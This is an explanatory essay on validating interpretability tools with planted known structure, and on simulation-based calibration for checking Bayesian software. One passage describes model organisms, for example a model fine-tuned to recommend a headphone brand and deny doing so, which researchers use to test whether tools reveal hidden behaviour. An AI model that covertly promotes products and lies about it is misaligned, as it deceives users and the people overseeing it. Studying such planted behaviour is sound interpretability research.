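# Testing interpretability tools on planted structure, and what simulation-based calibration teaches about it

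## Why interpretability tools are tested on known answers

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. A network processes an input, such as a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, to compute further numbers called activations, and the last layer produces the output. Anyone with access to the network can read all these numbers and still not know how it works. An interpretability tool is a procedure that turns the numbers into something a person can follow, such as a list of the concepts a layer represents or a diagram of the parts that carry out a task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

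Nobody has a correct account of an ordinary trained network to compare with an interpretability tool's output. So researchers plant a known structure in some data or in a network, run the tool, and see how much of the structure it recovers. Statisticians have long checked their own procedures similarly, using simulated data. The most developed form of their check, simulation-based calibration, is a useful guide to how much this kind of test can prove.

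### Plausible explanations are cheap

Researchers often describe a part of a network by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this often yields a sensible-looking description even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the activations. They also cite an experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which people read very different meanings into the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

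*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis. The paper's AI version of the experiment uses a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still contained patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success. A standard correction for running many tests at once removes the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to deal with, because even random arithmetic preserves some information about the input words, so a classifier can find sentiment in the activations of a network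 that doesn't use it.

Plausibility barely helps to tell right explanations from wrong ones, though this doesn't mean that plausible explanations are usually wrong. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that current evaluation habits reward explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful".

### What the tools look for

Much of this work concerns features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. For example, if a layer produces 1,000 numbers for each word and French text always shifts those numbers in the same pattern, that pattern is the direction of a "French" feature. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that pushing the activations along the direction should also change what the model does, for instance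 by making it more likely to write French.

Networks may represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A layer with only two numbers can represent two features without interference, as arrows at right angles. It can represent a third if the arrows point 120 degrees apart, but then the features interfere. When one feature is fully on, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5 instead of zero. A network can tolerate that error if the features seldom occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, though many interpretability methods rely on it.

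The sparse autoencoder is the standard attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small model that learns to rewrite each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder produces a list of strengths *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder *D* multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

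The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the total strength in use, and λ balances the two. Given enough data from the two-number layer, a successful autoencoder would return the three arrows. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described these models as "a valuable tool". But the formula does not measure whether the directions are the ones the network uses. Its value is a proxy score, a measure of quality that anyone can compute without knowing the correct answer.

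Other tools look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular computation. For example, small two-layer language models learn to continue repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B they predict C. Two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) are enough to do this. One head copies information about each letter to the next position, so the position of C contains the information that the previous letter was B. At the final B, the other head uses this information to locate C and predicts it as the next letter.

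Researchers test such a claim with ablation. They replace part of the internal signal with zeros, an average, or the signal from another input, and see what changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is" with some activations replaced by those from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, those activations matter for telling the two countries apart. The test can't show which activations carry information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

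A faithfulness score measures how much of a behaviour remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. If the whole network gives C a probability of 0.8 and the two heads alone give it 0.6, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency, and note that researchers often count a circuit as faithful only if removing it also damages the behaviour. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

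Tests like these work on any network and give much better evidence than a plausible story, but they can't settle which explanation is correct. Large networks often contain several mechanisms that would each produce the same behaviour alone, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that incompatible explanations can therefore pass the same causal tests. We can only check whether a tool returns the right answer if we already know what that answer is.

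### Where an answer can be planted

The simplest way to plant known structure is to generate synthetic activations without a network. An experimenter might choose 500 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, switch on a few at random for each sample, add them up, and train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting vectors. The experimenter knows every direction, which ones were on in each sample, and how strongly. Measuring recovery then mostly means counting how many of the 500 directions appear in the learned dictionary. The assumption is that real activations also have this form. Some evidence supports it, including the success of simple linear methods at reading and steering models, but researchers have also found representations that single directions describe badly.

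Experimenters can also plant a known answer in the weights of a working network. They can set the weights by hand, compile them from a short program, or train a network under a constraint that pushes it towards a prescribed algorithm. With handmade or compiled weights, they know which component performs each step. With a trained network, they can check that it follows the prescribed algorithm, but they have to presume that no other part of it does the same job by another route. That presumption is unsafe. When researchers trained a small network to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), it learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which they understood only in retrospect. The trade-off is that the weights people know best tend to look least like the product of ordinary training.

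The remaining option is to plant a behaviour in a language model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Researchers might train a model to recommend one brand of headphones and to deny doing so, then test whether a tool reveals the behaviour. They call such a model a model organism. They know the training examples exactly and can confirm the behaviour by questioning the model. Because they don't know how the model stores the behaviour, they can check a tool's findings about what the model does but not about the mechanism. They also have to assume that a behaviour planted this way resembles one that arose during ordinary training.

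### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have the same trouble with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried their field's methods on a system that was already understood, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. "Unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level," Jonas said in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Another team had already removed the packaging from several of these chips, photographed the silicon and worked out the wiring of the 3,510 main transistors. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviours, much as they would treat the behaviours of an animal.

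They began their causal tests with lesions, disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 186 transistors were essential to just one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so the usual logic of lesion studies would be wrong to label some of them Donkey Kong transistors. The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

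Recordings of the chip's activity were similarly misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a neuron might appear "tuned" to some property of an image. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these transistors and knew that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. Average activity over regions of the chip had rhythms that looked much like those of a brain, but they were by-products of the computation.

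Other methods got some things right. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another, correctly linked the chip's registers (small stores of data) to the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic). But it also wrongly linked two independent parts of the instruction decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A technique that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six components found two real signals, the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and they chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results.

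I'd call that mixture the most instructive part of the study.

The same procedures produced true findings, false ones, and true but unhelpful ones. All seemed equally credible, and they could be told apart only because the chip's design was known. No method recovered what electrical engineering students learn about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, operates on its registers and stores the result. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all the data.

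Jonas and Kording concluded that methods for studying brains should first pass a test on man-made systems complex enough to break the methods' assumptions as a brain does. They conceded that a brain is not a processor. They also partly blamed their experiment, because booting a game exercises many functions at once, and lesioning the chip might have revealed more if it had been repeating a single operation.

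Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agreed that the tools need testing but preferred trained networks to chips, partly because nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. She argued that analysts who know the answer can let it guide them and then credit the method with the discovery. Tidy test data also favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She proposed testing the hypothesis a tool suggests with new experiments on the same network. A fixed scoring rule, or analysts who don't know what their colleagues planted, would remove much of the danger of hindsight. Neither would correct the bias towards simple mechanisms, and a tool refined on simple planted structures may become good at finding only simple structures.

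### Prior, posterior and interval

Jonas and Kording judged by eye how much they had learned. Statisticians have a stricter way to use known answers. Explaining it requires three terms, which a grocer's work can illustrate.

A grocer wants to know what share of the apples in a large delivery is bruised. Past deliveries suggest between 5 and 16 percent, most likely around 10. The prior is this spread of belief before the grocer opens a crate. The grocer then inspects 100 apples and finds 16 bruised. This is higher than past deliveries suggested, so a sensible estimate lies between the two, at around 13 percent. The posterior is the updated spread of belief. The grocer might summarize it by reporting being 90 percent sure that the share lies between 9 and 17 percent, a range called an interval.

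It takes many deliveries to check whether the grocer's "90 percent sure" is justified. Over 100 deliveries, about 90 of the grocer's intervals should contain the true share of bruised apples. An assistant could check this by counting every apple. If only 60 intervals contain the true share, the grocer is overconfident. Statisticians call this proportion the coverage. A computer can simulate deliveries with known shares of bruised apples, so that no one has to count. Simulation-based calibration builds on this idea by checking where each true value ranks among draws from the posterior.

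The grocer can rely on the result because the next delivery will probably resemble the ones in the test. Interpretability researchers have less reason to expect such a resemblance. Even if a tool recovers every direction planted in synthetic activations, every step of a compiled program and every behavior trained into a fine-tuned model, it is unclear how far to trust its output on a network where nobody knows the answer.

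## How simulation-based calibration works

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a correct program fails the obvious test of a statistical procedure and a broken one passes it. The test is to pick one true value, simulate data from it, and see whether the procedure recovers that value.

### One known value

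In the example, an unknown quantity μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A single measurement *y* equals μ plus normal noise with variance 1. The prior and the measurement are equally informative, so the posterior mean lies halfway between 0 and *y*, and the posterior variance is 0.5.

A tester sets the true μ to 0, simulates a measurement and gets *y* = 2.1. Only about 4 percent of measurements fall that far from the true value. The correct posterior then has mean 1.05 and standard deviation √0.5, or about 0.71. (Talts and colleagues print the standard deviation as 0.5, which is the variance.) The posterior's 80 percent interval runs from about 0.14 to 1.96 and does not contain the true value, so the correct program seems to have failed.

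Suppose a programmer mistakenly sets both variances to 10. The prior and the measurement still carry equal weight, so the posterior mean is again 1.05, but the posterior variance is now 5. The 80 percent interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.9. It contains the true value, 0, so the broken program seems to have recovered it.

An 80 percent interval should miss the true value a fifth of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. A single hit is also weak evidence of correctness if the interval is wide enough to contain almost anything. Simpson (2018), in *better check yo self wreck yo self*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, goes further, saying that recovering parameters from simulated data "literally checks nothing". A commenter objected, fairly, that such tests catch a lot of bugs. If the program had returned a posterior centred on 40, one run would have exposed the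 fault, but one run can't show whether the stated uncertainty is the right size.

Running the test repeatedly with the truth fixed at 0 doesn't solve the problem either. The correct 80 percent interval contains 0 whenever *y* is between −1.81 and 1.81, which happens 93 percent of the time. With the truth fixed at 2, the correct interval contains it only 43 percent of the time, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0. Neither figure is 80 percent, even though the program is correct. Posterior intervals have their stated coverage on average over true values drawn from the prior, and under this prior values near 0 are much more common than values near 2. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) contrasts this with frequentist calibration, which holds the true value fixed and measures how often intervals contain it as the data vary.

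So a tester needs many true values, and the prior determines how often each should come up.

### Prior and posterior must agree

When the true values come from the prior, correct posteriors have to satisfy certain identities, whatever the model. Talts and colleagues start from this one:

π(θ) = ∫∫ π(θ | *y*) π(*y* | θ₀) π(θ₀) d*y* dθ₀

Here π(θ) is the prior, θ₀ is a true value drawn from it, *y* is a dataset simulated from θ₀, and π(θ | *y*) is the posterior for that dataset. The integrals average the posterior over all true values and datasets, and the result is the prior. The grocer's estimate will go up after some samples of apples and down after others, but if it went up on average, the grocer should have started with a higher estimate.

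We can check the identity in the example with μ. Across simulations the measurement has variance 2, so the posterior mean, *y*/2, has variance 0.5. Adding the variance of 0.5 within each posterior gives 1, the variance of the prior. The broken program's posteriors instead average to a distribution with variance 0.5 + 5 = 5.5.

Simulation-based calibration uses a slightly different property, which concerns each possible dataset separately. Suppose a computer simulates a huge number of deliveries for the grocer, drawing the bruised share from the prior each time, and keeps only those in which exactly 16 of the 100 inspected apples were bruised. By definition, the true shares in those deliveries will follow the correct posterior for 16 bruised apples. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that the literature often confuses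 the two properties. They constructed wrong posteriors that pass a check based on one property and fail a check based on the other, though they suspect that such cases rarely arise by accident.

### The procedure

Most Bayesian software describes a posterior by producing a list of random draws from it, since the exact formula is usually out of reach. Simulation-based calibration needs only these draws:

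1. Draw a true value θ₀ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset *y* from the model, using θ₀.
3. Run the software on *y* to get *L* draws, θ₁ to θ_L, from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ₀. This count is the rank of the true value, and it can be anything from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat all this *N* times and plot a histogram of the *N* ranks.

Most models have several parameters, and "smaller" makes sense only for single numbers. The tester therefore chooses a test quantity *f*, which turns the parameters into one number. It might be one of the parameters, the difference between two of them, or an average over a region of a map. The rank is then

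*r* = Σₗ 1[*f*(θₗ) < *f*(θ₀)]

where the sum runs over the *L* draws and 1[·] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Each test quantity gets its own histogram.

The chapter *Simulation-Based Calibration* in the user's guide to Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, gives an example with *L* = 4. The true mean is 1.01, and the four posterior draws of the mean are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of them are below 1.01, so the rank is 2. In the same simulation, the true standard deviation is 0.23 and only one of the posterior draws of the standard deviation is below it, so the rank is 1.

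If the posterior is correct and the draws are independent, every rank from 0 to *L* is equally likely. For any given dataset, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior, as with the grocer's 16 bruised apples, and the software's draws come from the same distribution. In Stan's example, the true value and the software's four draws are therefore five independent draws from one distribution, and someone who saw the five numbers without labels could not tell which was the true value. It is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between, so each rank has probability 1/5. In general, the probability is 1/(*L* + 1). Because this holds for every dataset, it also holds over all the datasets together.

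Talts and colleagues prove the same thing with an integral. Let *p* be the share of the posterior that lies below the true value. Each draw falls below the true value with probability *p*, so the rank has a binomial distribution. And because the true value is itself a draw from the posterior, *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaging over *p* gives

∫₀¹ (*L* choose *r*) *p*ʳ (1 − *p*)^(*L* − *r*) d*p* = 1/(*L* + 1)

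for every rank *r*. The shape of the posterior has dropped out. This is why the method works for complicated models whose correct posterior nobody can calculate.

The argument assumes that no two numbers are equal. Ties are common when a quantity, such as a count, takes only a few values, and they make the distribution of positions non-uniform. Modrák and colleagues restore uniformity by choosing at random among the tied positions.

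The tester has to write the model twice, once in the program that simulates the data and once in the program that fits it. Stan's guide calls this duplication "a blessing and a curse", since it doubles the opportunities for mistakes but also gives a way to catch them. Uneven ranks show that something doesn't match, but not whether the error is in the simulator, the fitted model or the algorithm.

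### Reading the histogram

The histogram's shape often indicates what kind of error the software makes. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls below or above nearly all the draws too often, so very low and very high ranks are too common and the histogram has a ∪ shape. If the posteriors are too wide, the true value falls near the middle of the draws too often, which gives a ∩ shape. A slope indicates bias. When the posteriors lean towards values that are too large, most of the draws exceed the true value, so low ranks pile up on the left, while a lean towards values that are too small makes high ranks pile up on the right.

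Talts and colleagues deliberately produced a ∪-shaped rank histogram by simulating the slope of a regression line from a prior with standard deviation 10, then fitting a model whose prior had standard deviation 1. Stan computed the posteriors accurately for the wrong model, so they were too narrow.

This way of reading the histogram shapes comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters run a model many times and record where the actual weather ranks among the predictions. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill (2001) warned that unreliable forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. Similarly, some wrong posteriors pass simulation-based calibration.

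Even a perfect procedure gives a slightly uneven histogram, because the number of simulations is finite. Talts and colleagues therefore draw a grey band that should contain 99 percent of the bars if the ranks are uniform. With *N* simulations and *B* equal bins, the count in each bin has a binomial distribution with *N* trials and probability 1/*B*, and the band runs from its 0.5th to its 99.5th percentile. They found that about 20 simulations per bin balances detail against noise well. Choosing *L* so that *L* + 1 divides evenly into bins also helps, for example by using 1,023 draws instead of 1,000.

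Following that rule, a tester with 20 bins would run 400 simulations. Each bin should hold about 20 ranks, and the band runs from 10 to 32. If the posteriors are normal with half the correct standard deviation, the two outermost bins will each hold about 82 ranks and the middle bins about 10, which is easy to see. Detecting a posterior that is only 5 percent too narrow would take far more than 400 simulations.

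The band applies to each bar separately, so with 20 bars, about one correct procedure in six will have at least one bar outside it. The result also depends on the choice of bins. In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) show a sample of 250 values that stays within its 95 percent limits when sorted into 20 bins but not when sorted into 50. They prefer a cumulative plot, which shows for each rank what share of the simulations had that rank or a lower one. If the ranks are uniform, the curve is close to a straight diagonal line, and their band around that line contains the whole curve 95 percent of the time. The plot needs no bins, and the band already accounts for checking many ranks at once.

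Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximate method, on a model of HIV prevalence across Kenya, with 1,000 simulations. Every bar of the histogram stayed inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. This small bias makes sense because the approximation is less accurate when a survey finds few positive cases. They still considered INLA good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was around 5.4 percent, but not for a country like Australia, where it was 0.1 percent.

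### From ranks to coverage

The rank of the true value among the draws determines which intervals contain it. Suppose the software produces 999 draws, and the tester builds a 90 percent interval from the 50th smallest draw to the 950th. The interval contains the true value exactly when the rank is between 50 and 949. That is 900 of the 1,000 possible ranks, so if all ranks are equally likely, the coverage is 90 percent. The same reasoning works for any interval between two of the draws. Modrák and colleagues write that the method can be understood as checking the coverage of intervals of every width.

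It works in the other direction as well, so a tester can calculate what a given error does to coverage. Take a normal posterior with the right mean but half the correct standard deviation. A correct 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean. The software's interval extends 1.645 of its own standard deviations, which is only 0.82 of the correct ones. A normal variable falls within 0.82 standard deviations of its mean about 59 percent of the time. So the software's "90 percent" intervals contain the truth 59 percent of the time, about as often as those of the overconfident grocer. The same calculation gives the other entries here:

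| Stated confidence | Coverage with half the correct standard deviation | Coverage with twice the correct standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 82% |
| 80% | 48% | 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 67% | 99.99% |

The program with both variances set to 10, which looked fine when the tester tried a single value, would do badly on this test. Its standard deviation is about 3.2 times too large, so its 80 percent intervals would miss the truth only about once in 20,000 simulations.

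Coverage at one level is a weaker check than the full set of ranks. A procedure's 90 percent intervals could miss the truth 10 percent of the time, as they should, but always on the same side. The procedure would pass the coverage check, but its rank histogram would have too many ranks at one end and too few at the other.

Modrák and colleagues prefer the name "simulation-based calibration *checking*", since the method measures miscalibration without changing the posterior. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) also correct the posterior. They took the model from the example with μ and deliberately made the posterior's standard deviation three times too small, which by the calculation above cuts the coverage of 90 percent intervals to about 42 percent. For each simulation, they then divided the difference between the truth and the posterior mean by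 the posterior's standard deviation. Across simulations, these scores should have a standard deviation of 1, but theirs was 3.08. Stretching every posterior by that factor raised the coverage of the 90 percent intervals to 90.9 percent, while the coverage of the 50 percent intervals was 47.5 percent. This was an easy case because every posterior was wrong by the same factor, so a single stretch could fix them all.

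### Earlier methods

Statisticians had been using these identities to find software errors for more than a decade before 2018. Geweke compared two ways of simulating parameters and data together in *Getting it right* (2004). One draws the parameters from the prior and then the data from the parameters. The other alternates between using the software under test to draw parameters given the current data and drawing new data given those parameters. If the software is correct, both produce the same distribution in the long run, so their averages should match. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

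It needs only one long run, but the tester has to modify the software so that it keeps replacing its own data, which may be impossible with a closed program. The back-and-forth simulation can also be very slow to converge, because the current data constrain the next parameters and those parameters constrain the next data, so each step is small.

Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, tested software without modifying it. They drew true parameter values from the prior, simulated a dataset from each draw, fitted each dataset separately, and recorded the fraction of posterior draws below the true value. If the software is correct, this fraction is uniform between 0 and 1, given infinitely many posterior draws and a continuous parameter. They converted each fraction to the corresponding standard normal quantile, then summed the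 squares of these quantiles into a single statistic that is sensitive to fractions near 0 and 1.

One of their tests used a model of six groups with between 11 and 33 observations each. They planted a bug that made the program use the total number of observations, 133, instead of the size of each group. Twenty simulations, with 5,000 draws each, were enough to produce extreme statistics for every parameter. The correct program produced no unusual statistics.

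But the method could also raise false alarms. Simpson recalls that the 2018 project began when the team tried to use it to compare two statistical programs and kept getting bad results, even on models they knew worked. One cause was that with *L* draws the fraction can take only *L* + 1 values, including exactly 0 and exactly 1, which correspond to points infinitely far out on the normal curve. With 100 draws and 10,000 simulations, a perfect program would produce about 200 such cases, and any one of them makes the sum infinite. Talts and colleagues avoided this by using the ranks themselves, whose distribution is exactly uniform for any number of draws.

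The other cause was autocorrelation. Many programs explore the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through it step by step, so each draw resembles the one before. A chain may therefore spend most of a run on one side of the true value, which makes ranks of 0 and *L* too common. The resulting spikes look much like the ∪ shape of an overconfident posterior. Talts and colleagues recommend thinning, or keeping only every *k*th draw. If a chain of 5,000 draws carries as much information as 100 independent ones, the tester keeps every 50th. Thinning leaves some correlation, but it removed the spikes in their experiments.

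They tried it on a well-known dataset about the effect of the same teaching intervention in eight schools. One parameter describes how much the effect varies between schools. When the model is written in the usual way, Stan's algorithm has trouble exploring small values of this parameter, and the histogram was clearly lopsided. They then rewrote the model in a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to explore. The new histogram still had a spike at one end without thinning, but thinning made it flat. The error had come from the computation, not the model.

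Simulation-based calibration takes a lot of computing because the tester has to fit the model hundreds or thousands of times before analyzing any real data. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the 2018 examples took a few hours at most on computing clusters. Much of that computing goes into simulated datasets that look nothing like the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that checks whether the inference works for the observed data.

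The check does not work if the tester draws the true values from the posterior for the real data and changes nothing else. Cai and colleagues found that, for a normal model, even exact posteriors then appear miscalibrated. This happens because the true values no longer come from the prior that the analysis assumes. The same problem arose when the tester fixed the truth at 2 and the correct 80 percent interval contained it only 43 percent of the time.

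## What a passed calibration check does not show

A program can pass simulation-based calibration without using the data. In the earlier example with μ, the prior and the measurement noise both have variance 1, and the correct posterior has mean *y*/2 and standard deviation 0.71. A program that ignores the measurement and always returns draws from the prior would still pass.

### A procedure that returns the prior

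The true value and the program's draws both come from the prior, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. Coverage is also right, because the program's 90 percent interval always runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and 90 percent of the true values fall inside it. The program therefore passes both checks without using the data. An interpretability tool that gives much the same output for a trained network and a random one has a similar fault.

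Bürkner and colleagues therefore recommend also checking sharpness, which means preferring, among calibrated procedures, the one with the narrowest intervals. The correct posterior's 90 percent interval is 2.33 wide and the prior's is 3.29, so this check clearly favors the correct program. But the check requires a better program for comparison. A tester who has only one program may notice if its posterior equals the prior, but probably won't notice if it skips one data point in twenty.

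Simulation-based calibration can detect a program that returns the prior by using a test quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters. Many statisticians believed it never could, and Modrák and colleagues traced this belief to the test quantities in common use, which were almost always the parameters themselves. By default, they suggest using the joint likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the model gives the whole dataset for particular parameter values. With a single measurement, the likelihood is higher the closer μ is to *y*.

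The tester computes the likelihood at the true value and at each of the program's draws, then ranks the true value's likelihood among those of the draws. If the draws come from the correct posterior, the true value and a draw are interchangeable, so each has the higher likelihood half the time. A draw from the prior tends to have a lower likelihood than the true value, because it doesn't depend on the measurement, which the true value produced.

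The size of the disadvantage is easy to work out. Let ε be the measurement noise and *d* the true value minus the draw. The true value lies at a distance |ε| from the measurement and the draw at a distance |ε + *d*|. The true value is closer exactly when *d* and *d* + 2ε have the same sign. These are two normal variables with correlation 2/√12, or about 0.58, so the probability that their signs match is

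1/2 + arcsin(0.58)/π ≈ 0.70

The true value therefore has the higher likelihood 70 percent of the time instead of 50, and high ranks are too common.

The ranks of μ itself looked uniform only because two errors cancelled. The true value exceeds a draw from the prior two-thirds of the time when *y* is positive and one-third of the time when *y* is negative. Modrák and colleagues prove that if a posterior is wrong about some quantity but still passes the check on it, the ranks must be uneven for some subset of the datasets. A tester could check subsets separately, but each would contain fewer simulations. A well-chosen data-dependent quantity makes the errors add up across all the simulations.

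They also prove that, for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will expose the error. One that always works is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density the program uses. Computing this ratio requires the correct posterior, and anyone who had that wouldn't need the check. For the program that returns the prior, though, the ratio equals the likelihood divided by a number that depends only on *y*. Dividing by that number doesn't change the ranks, so the likelihood works as well as the ratio in this case.

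Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two correlated unknowns and three data points. When the program returned the prior, the likelihood revealed the bug after a handful of simulations. When the program ignored only the first data point, it took about 20 simulations. They then increased the data to 20 points and again made the program ignore one. Even after 1,000 simulations, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy, because losing one point in 20 hardly changes the posterior. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the bug fairly quickly, but a tester would have to suspect that point first.

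Checking the likelihood also helps detect errors in how parameters depend on each other. In another of their experiments, the program gave each of the two unknowns the right posterior but treated them as independent, when their correlation should have been 0.8. Both unknowns passed the check. The posterior standard deviation was about 25 percent too small for their sum and more than twice as large as it should have been for their difference, so the sum and difference failed, as did the likelihood. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, ran 999 simulations and found uniform ranks for three parameters checked one at a time. It correctly cautions that this doesn't show that the joint posterior is correct.

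The likelihood is not always the best quantity to check. Modrák and colleagues also tested a program for estimating a set of proportions sorted by size, with an exponent that was off by one. Checking the likelihood was slow to reveal the mistake, while checking the smallest proportion or the prior density revealed it quickly, as one would expect when a mistake affects the prior. Testers can check more quantities, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

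### Averaging posteriors is a different check

The program that returns the prior also passes the check that the posterior, averaged over simulated datasets, equals the prior. Modrák and colleagues use a coin to show how that check differs from simulation-based calibration. The coin's probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After one toss, the correct posterior density is 2θ for heads and 2(1 − θ) for tails. A program that swaps the two still averages to the prior, because the two densities add up to 2 and heads and tails are equally likely, but it fails simulation-based calibration because its ranks are far from uniform.

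The same happens in the example with μ if a sign error centres the program's posterior on −*y*/2. The average posterior still has mean 0 and variance 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the prior. But the 90 percent intervals contain the true value only about 54 percent of the time, so simulation-based calibration would quickly detect the error.

For the coin, Modrák and colleagues also constructed a wrong posterior whose ranks for θ are uniform but whose average is not the prior. A program that blends the correct posterior with the prior passes the averaging check, but in the coin example it fails simulation-based calibration, even with θ as the only test quantity. This difference between the two checks matters in practice because some papers had argued that simulation-based calibration can't detect such a blend.

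### Failure on the dataset at hand

Simulation-based calibration averages over every dataset that the prior makes plausible, but an analyst usually has just one. Suppose a program computes the correct posterior for μ unless a measurement exceeds 3, in which case it keeps the right width but centres the posterior on 0. Only 1.7 percent of simulated measurements exceed 3, or about 7 in a run of 400. In most of those 7 simulations, the rank of the true value falls in the top bin of a 20-bin histogram, which then holds about 25 ranks instead of 20. That is well inside the band from 10 to 32, so the program will probably pass.

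If the real measurement is 3.5, the correct 90 percent interval runs from 0.59 to 2.91. The program reports −1.16 to 1.16, which has a 20 percent chance of containing the true value.

More simulations would eventually expose this program, but no number of them would expose one whose errors cancel exactly. For positive *y*, such a program might report the *p*² quantile where it should report the *p* quantile, so that its reported median is the correct 25th percentile. For negative *y*, it would make the mirror-image mistake. The chance that the true value's rank falls in the lowest fraction *x* of ranks is then *x*² for positive *y* and 2*x* − *x*² for negative *y*. These average to exactly *x*, so the ranks are uniform although nearly every posterior is wrong. Modrák and colleagues built a similar case and found that checking the absolute value of μ revealed the error immediately. They had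 to work hard to construct the case, and they doubt that ordinary bugs behave this way.

Partial cancellation is more plausible when a method has several components. Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2025), in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, estimate a posterior with several neural classifiers, one for each parameter or small group of parameters. They point out that overconfidence in some classifiers and underconfidence in others can produce good overall coverage, so they check each one separately.

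Posterior SBC (SBC is short for simulation-based calibration), the version of the check that Säilynoja and colleagues propose for observed data, takes its true values from the posterior. That alone isn't enough, because the analysis would still assume the original prior, so every later fit also includes the real data:

1. Fit the model to the real data and draw a value θ′ from the posterior. This value now plays the part of the truth.
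2. Simulate a new dataset from θ′.
3. Fit the model to the real and simulated data together, and take draws from the resulting posterior.
4. Rank θ′ among these draws, then repeat and check the ranks as in the ordinary method.

This works because a posterior can serve as the prior for the next batch of data. With a real measurement of 3.5, the correct first posterior for μ has mean 1.75 and variance 1/2. After a simulated measurement *y*′, the second has mean (3.5 + *y*′)/3 and variance 1/3. Using the first posterior as the prior and observing only *y*′ gives the same result, so θ′ and the new draws are interchangeable.

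The program that fails above 3 does badly here. It draws its "true" values from a posterior with mean 0 and variance 1/2. Every later fit includes the real measurement of 3.5, so the program again centres the posterior on 0, now with variance 1/3. The true values are too spread out for these narrower posteriors, and in 400 simulations each of the two outermost bins holds about 36 ranks instead of the expected 20.

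Säilynoja and colleagues use a model with no deliberate bug as their main example. It has 50 groups of five observations each, with one parameter for how much the groups differ and another for the noise within a group. The model can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways. The "centred" version samples each group's mean directly, while the "non-centred" version samples how far each group's mean lies from the overall mean, in units of the variation between groups. After 500 simulations from the prior, both versions seemed well calibrated.

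They then ran posterior SBC on two datasets. In one, the groups differed a lot and the noise was small. The centred version passed, but the non-centred one was miscalibrated for the overall mean and for the variation between groups. In the other, the groups hardly differed and the noise was large. The centred version often overestimated the variation between groups, while the non-centred one stayed within the limits. The ordinary check had not shown which version to trust, because that depended on the data.

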